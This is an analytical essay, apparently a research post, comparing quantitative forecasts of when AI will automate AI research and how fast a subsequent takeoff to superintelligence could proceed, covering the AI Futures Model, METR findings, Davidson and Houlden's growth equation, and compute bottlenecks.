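titotal objected that these simulations would predict a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The table above shows the same problem. Shortening the starting horizon a thousandfold, from 70 minutes to about 4 seconds, has the same effect as making the target a thousand times longer. With a one-year target and accelerating growth, it delays the result by only nine months. A forecast that barely changes when present-day AI becomes a thousand times worse relies mostly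 on the assumed curve. titotal also argued that the curve matched past horizons poorly and that the forecasters had given too little reason for choosing it.

This is a strong objection to the model but not to the possibility of acceleration, since a trend that really does accelerate will be insensitive to its starting point in the same way. The forecasters therefore needed independent evidence of acceleration, but they had little of it.

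Lifland had already revised the forecast in May 2025 after earlier feedback. The revised version gave a lower but still substantial probability of a superhuman coder by 2027, and Lifland added an analysis of how much the accelerating curve mattered. After a further revision in June, titotal thought that some of the objections had been addressed but most still stood.

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, and the project acknowledged that more of the shift came from better modelling, including a corrected treatment of how AI speeds up research, than from new evidence. Lifland's personal median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and Lifland later judged the personal estimate to be better.

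The replacement still allowed for accelerating horizons, so it did not settle titotal's main objection. In response, titotal asked for validation against real data. The uplift and revenue anchors added in August 2026 partly addressed the criticism by making the model less dependent on a curve that nobody could measure.

### Earlier models based on compute

Before METR's time horizons, forecasters usually estimated how much compute it would take to match the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors (2020) estimated the compute needed to train such a system and gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE set the compute requirement in the same way, but also model the automation of research. They divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective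 compute AI needs to automate all of them than to automate the first 20%. Automating tasks speeds up software progress, though ideas also become harder to find. GATE also includes feedback from the wider economy, which the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model leave out. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. These dates are close to Kwa's, but the brain is a doubtful guide to how much compute an AI needs, and forecasters can now directly observe how much research work AI does.

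### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had raised Anthropic's overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace research staff as well as programmers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

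They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the levels of automation Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point of ability | July or December 2027 |
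| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last date comes from a small group of unusually fast simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date, because the combination implied slower growth than in most simulations that reached 1.7.

Filtering in this way treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose instead that a true speed-up of at least 1.7 made METR's estimate five times as likely as a lower speed-up would. The probability of a speed-up that large would then rise from 4% to only about 17%. The forecasters have other evidence and now think their old model was wrong, so their probability should be higher, but error in METR's estimate may still explain some of their surprise. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and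 falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Growth in training compute has not accelerated, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

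Putting an uplift of 12 into Kokotajlo's formula gives an automated coder in about four months, around March 2027. The result depends heavily on whether staff exaggerate. When they reported an uplift of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research guessed 1.75 for research engineering, which cuts the excess over 1 to a quarter of what staff reported. The same correction turns 12 into 3.75 and moves the date to January 2028. Cotra's separate estimate of 10 supports a smaller correction, but it relies on METR's figure and so cannot confirm it.

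Kwa's equations imply that, at the highest labour weight in Kwa's range, AI would already have to be doing about 86% of AI research and development to double software progress by itself. Lower weights would require an even larger share. Either automation has gone much further than Kwa expected in February, labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or something besides AI explains part of the acceleration.

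Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests experiment compute as a possible cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but a company can also run more experiments. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast without any help from AI. That part of the acceleration would last only as long as the company kept adding compute faster than before, and it would not bring the feedback loop any closer. Tadepalli also points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show how quickly an automated researcher would become superhuman in other fields.

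Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. This forecast fits the evidence better than the project's does. The November methods mostly agree on 2027, but nearly all of them build on Anthropic's recent pace or on what its staff report, and a lower estimate of AI's contribution would push most of their dates back together. A median in 2028 allows for that and is still much earlier than the same forecasters expected in August.

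## Estimating the pace after full automation

Forecasters have tried three methods of estimating how fast AI would improve after a superhuman AI researcher arrived, if that happened in 2027 or 2028. They have no trend to extend, because no company has ever run its research without people. AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts from the time human researchers would need on their own. A model that Davidson and Houlden published in 2025 uses an equation from the economics of growth. The AI Futures Model, which replaced AI 2027's calculations, tracks the improvement of research taste. The estimates differ by years, mostly because of one quantity that nobody has measured well.

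### Human years divided by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined that OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 but is not allowed to use it for research, so the same staff, with the same chips, have to reach the next milestone without it. They guessed how many years that would take, then divided by the progress multiplier to allow for the AI's help. The division is valid because the multiplier compares research from the same starting point, as Lifland noted in the AXRP interview.

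The multiplier rises as the AI improves, so they interpolated it exponentially between milestones. A simple way to rework their figures is to let the multiplier grow by the same factor for each equal share of the work. If the gap takes humans *H* years, and the multiplier rises from *m*<sub>0</sub> to *m*<sub>1</sub>, then

calendar years = *H* × (1/*m*<sub>0</sub> − 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>) / ln(*m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>)

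For the first gap this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about 0.4 years.

| Gap | Years for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

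The three gaps would take almost two years if the multiplier stayed at its starting value throughout each gap, but ten months if it rose as each gap progressed.

The published median for the first gap is lower because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. In those simulations, the gap takes no time. Including them lowers the median to a case where humans would need about 3.4 years, which gives 0.34.

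The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Adding up the published medians for the gaps gives nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, as in the AI 2027 story. The median of the total is longer than that sum because a gap can last decades but can't take less than zero time. In a more recent example, from the interview, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

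### Where the human years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of four years for the first gap is an average over several guesses about what a superhuman coder would lack. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training exercises in managing research, which humans could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that those exercises would need much more compute than the company has, so researchers would first have to find more efficient methods, which would take about five years. They gave another 30% to a deeper limitation, such as learning too slowly from limited data, and again guessed about five years, because researchers had overcome similar barriers in game-playing AI within a decade.

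They calculated the 19 years. They assumed that it takes 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, to automate the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Cumulative research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so the factor applies twice:

15 × 1.5<sup>2</sup> − 15 = 19 years

If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 20 × 2<sup>2</sup> − 20 = 60 years, and the gap would last 11 months instead of less than four months. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the table.

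For the last gap, they assumed that superintelligence is one and a half such jumps further on. The formula gives about 80 years with the middle values, and the median of the simulations is 95. Lifland considers the human-only years the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to even ask about them. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, and three of them gave a year for the second, about two and three times the published figures respectively.

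### Does coding 100 times faster make research 5 times faster?

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is based on the assumption that coding becomes about a hundred times faster. Under Amdahl's law alone, that speedup would give a multiplier of 5 only if coding were about 81% of the work, since 1 / (0.19 + 0.81/100) is roughly 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got to 5 by counting ways in which cheap coding lets a company use its chips better:

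| Effect | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical AIs share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from scheduling. If a company that normally gives its best team 20% of its chips gave it all of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the team would go only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If the code for the next experiment is ready almost at once, the team can keep all the chips busy and go about five times faster. Some of the gain also comes from AIs that monitor experiments overnight and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

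The effects multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They are plausible, and Amdahl's law leaves them out, but multiplying separate guesses tends to overestimate the total. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. An earlier study asked five current or former employees of AI companies about a huge increase in AI labour. Their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to 14, but their direct estimates of the total averaged 5. Reducing 5.8 by the same proportion would give about 2. If the starting multiplier were 2 instead of 5, the first gap would take almost nine months instead of five.

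To estimate the pace with a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead. If everyone at the company worked 30 times faster, each hour of their work would come with a thirtieth of the compute. The median guess of six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for AI companies, whose research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They tripled that for having 30 times as many workers, multiplied it by 2.5 for having everyone as good as the best, and roughly halved it because copies of one AI produce similar ideas, which gave 26. With the survey's 60%, the result would have been about twice as high.

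The last two multipliers are further extrapolations. In the small survey described earlier, friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated that a company whose staff all had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with median taste. Applying that factor twice gives about a tenfold increase, which produces the multiplier of 250. The final factor of 8 is a guess.

### Davidson and Houlden's growth equation

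The model that Davidson and Houlden built for Forethought does without human-only years. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, so that it has 900 times as much research labour. From then on its stock of chips stays constant. In a simplified form, software improves according to

d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*<sup>1 − b</sup> × *L*<sup>a</sup>

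*S* is the level of software and *L* is research labour. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, like β in Kwa's model, and *a* measures how much extra labour helps. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research labour from the same chips. *L* then grows in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*<sup>1 + a − b</sup>

Dividing by *S* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *S*<sup>a − b</sup>. When software doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>a − b</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>b − a</sup> times as long as the last one. The returns to software research, *r*, equal *a*/*b*, and the factor can also be written as

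2<sup>a(1/r − 1)</sup>

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *a* = 1, twice the labour makes research twice as fast. In that case, if *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 2<sup>−0.17</sup>, or 0.89, times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes a third as long as the first. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes about 20 times as long as the first.

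Davidson and Houlden use a much lower *a*, with a median of 0.3. They attribute half of software progress to labour and half to compute, and they assume that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The factors are then 0.97 for an *r* of 1.2 and 1.09 for an *r* of 0.7. Progress still speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but more gradually.

They ran the model many times with random values from these ranges:

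| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Benefit of extra labour, *a* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Years of progress, at recent rates, before software reaches its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The model lowers *r* a little with every doubling, until *r* reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit. In the median case, acceleration is therefore weak and ends early, though software keeps improving long afterwards.

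The initial speed-up is the jump in software progress when the 900-fold increase in labour arrives. In the model, thinking 30 times faster multiplies progress by 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many workers multiplies it by 30<sup>0.3</sup>, or 2.8, for a combined factor of 15. Estimates from surveys of researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AIs will already have found many of the easier improvements. Their figure is relative to the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024, so if AI now makes software research 1.5 times as fast, it corresponds to about 5 times today's pace.

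### Three years of progress in one

The model gives these probabilities:

| Total AI progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress here means what compute and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software. With chips held constant, three years' worth of total progress would therefore take six years' worth of software progress at its usual rate.

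Over a full year, the feedback loop matters less than these results might suggest. To make six years of software progress in one year, a company needs an average speed-up of 6, and the initial speed-up alone is at least that large in 60% of random draws. For ten years of total progress, it needs an average speed-up of 20, which the initial speed-up reaches in 17% of draws. Both percentages are within three percentage points of the model's results. Acceleration makes up for a small initial speed-up in some simulations, while a slowdown cancels a large one in others, and over a year the two effects roughly balance.

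Acceleration matters much more for short bursts of progress. Three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast as usual. The initial speed-up is that large in only 21% of draws, but 41% of simulations produce such a burst. The initial speed-up therefore matters most for forecasting how much AI will change in a year, while *r* matters for estimating how little time there might be to react.

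Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. After full automation, the same amount of progress would start from AIs that already match human researchers. Davidson and Houlden also cite Greenblatt's estimate of what six years' worth of progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute, would bring. In that estimate, a company with 30,000 expert-level AIs might end up with 30 million, each thinking four times faster than before and surpassing the best human experts by three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

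Two variants of the model test its simplifications. In one, the company has to train new models from scratch and, as progress speeds up, use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI's help increases gradually over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32%, but mostly because Davidson and Houlden also start that variant with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

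They rounded their main results to 60% and 20% and warned against putting much trust even in those numbers. By their rough calculation, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

### Acceleration from research taste

The AI Futures Model simulates the same research loop after the automated coder arrives, but coding soon matters less. Once code takes almost no effort to write, researchers mostly wait for experiments, and faster coding does not give them more chips to run them on. Better research taste still helps, because in the model a company that doubles its taste learns twice as much from the same experiments. According to the AI Futures Project, the time from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher depends mainly on how good the coder's taste already is, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research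 in the meantime.

After that, the feedback loop depends on AI's own research taste. Suppose that each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste by a factor of 10<sup>m</sup>, and that a company must increase its cumulative research by a factor of 10<sup>b</sup> to get the next tenfold gain. If *m* is greater than *b*, improving taste is enough to make progress accelerate, even without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The condition is the same as *r* > 1 in Davidson and Houlden's model, with *m* in place of *a*.

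In December 2025, Lifland's median parameters implied an *m* of 0.248 and a *b* of 0.315. A tenfold gain in software then makes taste 1.8 times as good, but cumulative research has to grow 2.1-fold for the next tenfold gain. Because taste improves by less than that, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, *m* was greater than *b* and the doublings got shorter. In 17%, they got shorter at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

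According to Lifland's interview, the project estimates *b* by fitting its model to the history of AI since the early 2010s. For *m*, it asks people at AI companies how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, then looks at how quickly AI has moved from median to top human performance in other fields. This is sensible when nobody has measured research taste directly, but AI's pace in those fields may be a poor guide to its pace in research.

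Small changes in these estimates determine whether the median case accelerates. In August 2026, Lifland raised the rate at which AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, and the ratio of top to median taste, from 3.7 to 4. Because *m* is proportional to the rate and to the logarithm of the ratio, these changes alone would raise it from 0.248 to about 0.29, still just below *b*. Kokotajlo's rate of 3 would raise it to about 0.37, and each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The two forecasters therefore disagree about whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down, even though they use the same model and interpret much the same evidence.

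### How long the takeoff lasts in the AI Futures Model

A company in the model can reach superintelligence even without acceleration from taste, because it keeps buying chips. With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that the takeoff from automated coder to superintelligence would last less than a year, and a 43% chance of less than three years.

Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI that designs better chips, runs factories and expands the rest of the economy, all of which would bring more compute. It also leaves out the chance that a company with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the whole takeoff, with a 20% chance that it would last more than about ten.

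In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a training delay by simulating the leading model's training run. The delay matters most after full automation, because even a few weeks of training can be long compared with the time between discoveries during a fast takeoff. Adding it made takeoffs somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters.

Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant had almost no effect, but it assumes that as research speeds up, a company can keep shortening its training runs by giving up roughly one software doubling in six. It also lets training runs get longer again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown milder. The explicit simulation is the better test of takeoffs that last only weeks or months, because a company cannot always trade better software for shorter training runs at the assumed rate.

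Brendan Halstead suspects that the model still omits some steps that take a fixed amount of time, because retraining was missing from it for so long. He therefore gave a 25% chance that the takeoff from automated coder to top-expert level lasts at least six months, regardless of the model's output. To allow for faster chip production, he also capped many simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. Together, these adjustments make both very short and long takeoffs less likely than in the model's output.

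### Why the methods disagree

We can compare the three methods by how long each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before. In AI 2027's table, cumulative research grows from 15 human years to 34 while the research speed multiplier rises tenfold. Research speed therefore doubles 3.3 times while cumulative research doubles 1.2 times, which makes *r* about 2.8. For the last gap, *r* is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project made the same comparison and got almost identical values.

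| Forecast | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Growth in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 2.8, then 1.6 | 0.64, then 0.78 | None |
| Davidson and Houlden, median | 1.2 at first | 0.89 at first | None |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's median, December 2025 | 0.8 (taste only) | 1.2 | Included |

Suppose research speed first doubles in three months and eventually rises a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the whole process takes ten months. At a ratio of 0.89 it takes 19 months, and at 1.2 it takes six and a half years. These figures ignore the limits of software and any new chips, but they show that modest differences in this ratio greatly change the length of the takeoff.

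The numbers differ because they come from different evidence. AI 2027's values follow from guesses about how long humans would need for each step. Davidson and Houlden start from data on how much less compute a given task requires each year, then adjust for other kinds of improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland objected that this undercounts new abilities. An old algorithm might never reach a new one's level with any amount of compute, just as Magnus Carlsen, one of the best chess players ever, could study for billions of years without matching the top chess programs. Davidson and Houlden double their estimate of *r* to account for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that too little.

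The objection has some force, but the AI Futures Project's own later work moved in the other direction. The project attributes most of the difference between its two models to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which it reached by looking at other fields instead of relying on intuition. Davidson and Houlden's median now lies between the project's two models and close to what Kokotajlo's parameters imply.

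The forecasts also have different starting and finishing points. AI 2027 measures the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, and its superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best human. Davidson and Houlden's AIs only match the people they replace, and their model counts years of progress without specifying how many it would take to reach superintelligence. Their 57% and the AI Futures Model's 26% don't conflict, because three years of progress in one year could easily fall short of superintelligence.

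A forecaster who needs a single estimate could start from Lifland's estimate of two years for the takeoff, while keeping a substantial chance of less than one year and a long tail beyond five. AI 2027's estimate of ten months is possible, but it relies on the most optimistic view of research taste and on the least evidence. Even with a weak feedback loop, AI would advance well beyond its present level. Kwa's model for METR includes no superhuman research taste and never quite reaches full automation, but Kwa still expects this scenario to lead to extremely powerful AI in the 2030s.

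The estimate should also depend on when automation arrives. In 35% of the AI Futures Model's simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, doublings shorten faster than those in AI 2027, which is about twice the share across all simulations. If AI improves quickly at coding and research for a given amount of effort, automation comes early and the takeoff is fast. If automation arrives as early as 2027, the takeoff is therefore likely to be shorter than the project's overall results from December 2025 implied. The forecasters partly assumed this link by specifying that fast improvement in coding goes with fast improvement in research taste. Kokotajlo has questioned the link, arguing that if automation takes until the late 2030s, companies will have accumulated so many chips that the takeoff could be extremely fast.

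## What could keep the speed-up small or end it early

Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about whether *r* is above 1, which would make progress accelerate. Here *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Even if *r* is above 1, other things could hold progress back. Researchers need chips for experiments, new models take weeks or months to train, software can't improve forever, and AI may be much worse at the parts of research that nobody can check quickly.

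### Estimating *r* from past research

Eth and Davidson explained the role of *r* with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes a research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would take only eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but *r* is about 0.6 in the first and about 1.7 in the second.

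Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, by measuring how much software has improved as human research effort has grown. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the first growth rate divided by the second. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems has improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4.

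That example covers all of computing and uses a very crude measure of effort. Eth and Davidson put more weight on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. It compared the fall in the compute needed for training with the number of researchers in the field, and gave an *r* of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's best guess was between 1 and 4 while the supply of chips keeps growing, and between 0.5 and 2 if that growth stops.

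In Forethought's later model, Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
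| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly cancel out, and most of them are guesses. If Davidson and Houlden overestimated any one upward adjustment by 20%, *r* would fall below 1.

The historical data are not good enough to settle this. A count of image recognition researchers leaves out help from other fields, and language models rely on residual connections, a technique from image recognition. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out universities. If university research has grown more slowly than company research, including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

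The growth of software efficiency is just as uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assumed that software efficiency, company staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make *r* 2.1. Its interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which would put *r* anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6. So even if everyone agreed on how fast research effort has grown, the data would be compatible with both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

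Labour and compute have grown together throughout the history of modern AI, so forecasters also have no past example of the case they care about, in which a company gets hundreds of times as much labour but no more chips.

### When labour grows and compute doesn't

The AI Futures Model combines labour and compute with a formula whose parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution, and usually quote the elasticity σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function:

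research effort = *L*<sup>w</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − w</sup>

Here *L* is labour, *C* is compute for experiments and *w* is the weight of labour. The table shows what happens if labour rises 100-fold, compute stays the same and the two have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour is useless without more compute) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
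| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 7 | About 100 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 35 | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would accelerate without limit. If σ is above 1, this requires *r* to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to start an explosion. But these conditions are for the very long run. With a σ of 0.87, research effort could rise a hundredfold before reaching the cap, which leaves room for a great deal of progress.

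In the Cobb-Douglas case, *r* times the weight of labour has to exceed 1. If a company spends its money efficiently, labour's share of the budget equals its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Multiplying by a third lowers the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to about 0.5, and an estimate of *r* for language models would have to be above 3 to meet the condition.

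Davidson and Houlden also use a Cobb-Douglas function, but they reduce *r* by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for compute. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of these experiments that companies can run has not increased. If that is right, the historical *r* already reflects a growing number of researchers working with a constant number of large experiments, and cutting it to a third would count the shortage twice. The threefold cut is appropriate if smaller experiments also matter, since companies can run far more of those than they used to.

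Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies do this when one input can easily replace the other, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models. Each such experiment has become more expensive, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

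Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as the final training runs. The error would not matter if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be invalid.

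The estimate that σ is zero also fits poorly with the historical record. It assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant. If extra researchers were useless without more large experiments, total research effort would not have grown at all in ten years, and software progress should have slowed as the easy ideas ran out. Progress seems to have stayed fairly steady. A σ somewhat below 1 is more plausible than either estimate, and it would mean that a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort less than tenfold.

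### Ways around a shortage of chips

Eth and Davidson point out that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps less if the useful experiments are the large ones, because better software also lets an AI company train a better leading model with the same chips. An experiment at that model's scale would then still take the same share of the company's chips.

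Learning more from small experiments would get around the shortage of compute. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If AI systems doing research could rely on experiments a tenth the size of those human researchers need, the same chips could run ten times as many. These systems could also focus on work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or building tools around an existing model.

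Some improvements, such as the Transformer, help more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. In that case, if a company stops adding chips, its models stop improving once they reach the limit, however good its researchers are. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for why past improvements helped more at large scale. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that don't need large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find improvements that nobody has looked for.

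AIs that do research also need chips to run. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In the table above, compute for experiments stays constant while labour rises, but a company with no new chips would have to take some from its experiments to run the extra AI labour.

### Is the loop strong enough already?

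To test the feedback loop without knowing σ, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to a company's research effort. In past data, multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points. With an *r* of 1, progress would accelerate without more chips or staff if each point added at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

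Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual speed-up per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little clear effect on engineers' speed. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, so the feedback loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

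The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. If AI made staff 1.55 times as productive, as Redwood Research guessed for Mythos Preview, the gain would be under 3% per point. But the threshold is no more certain. With tenfold software progress a year and an *r* of 2.1, it would be only 7%, and the staff's own figure would exceed it. METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled does not settle whether the gain passes the threshold, because Anthropic's compute was growing at the time and the test is about what would happen if compute were not growing.

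### Waiting for models to train

The training delay in the AI Futures Model can be long, because training takes an enormous number of operations and much of the work must happen in sequence, since each training update builds on the previous one. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 chips takes 29 days if each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The largest runs have taken several months.

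Companies choose how long a training run lasts. A longer run produces a better model from the same chips, but the model risks being out of date by the time it is finished. If research sped up greatly, that risk would grow and companies would prefer shorter runs.

Eth and Davidson give an example of how a company could shorten its training runs and still improve its models. Suppose training takes two months and researchers make it 30 times as efficient. The company can cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. If each run took half as long as the last, all the runs after the two-month one would together take less than two months, however many there were. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

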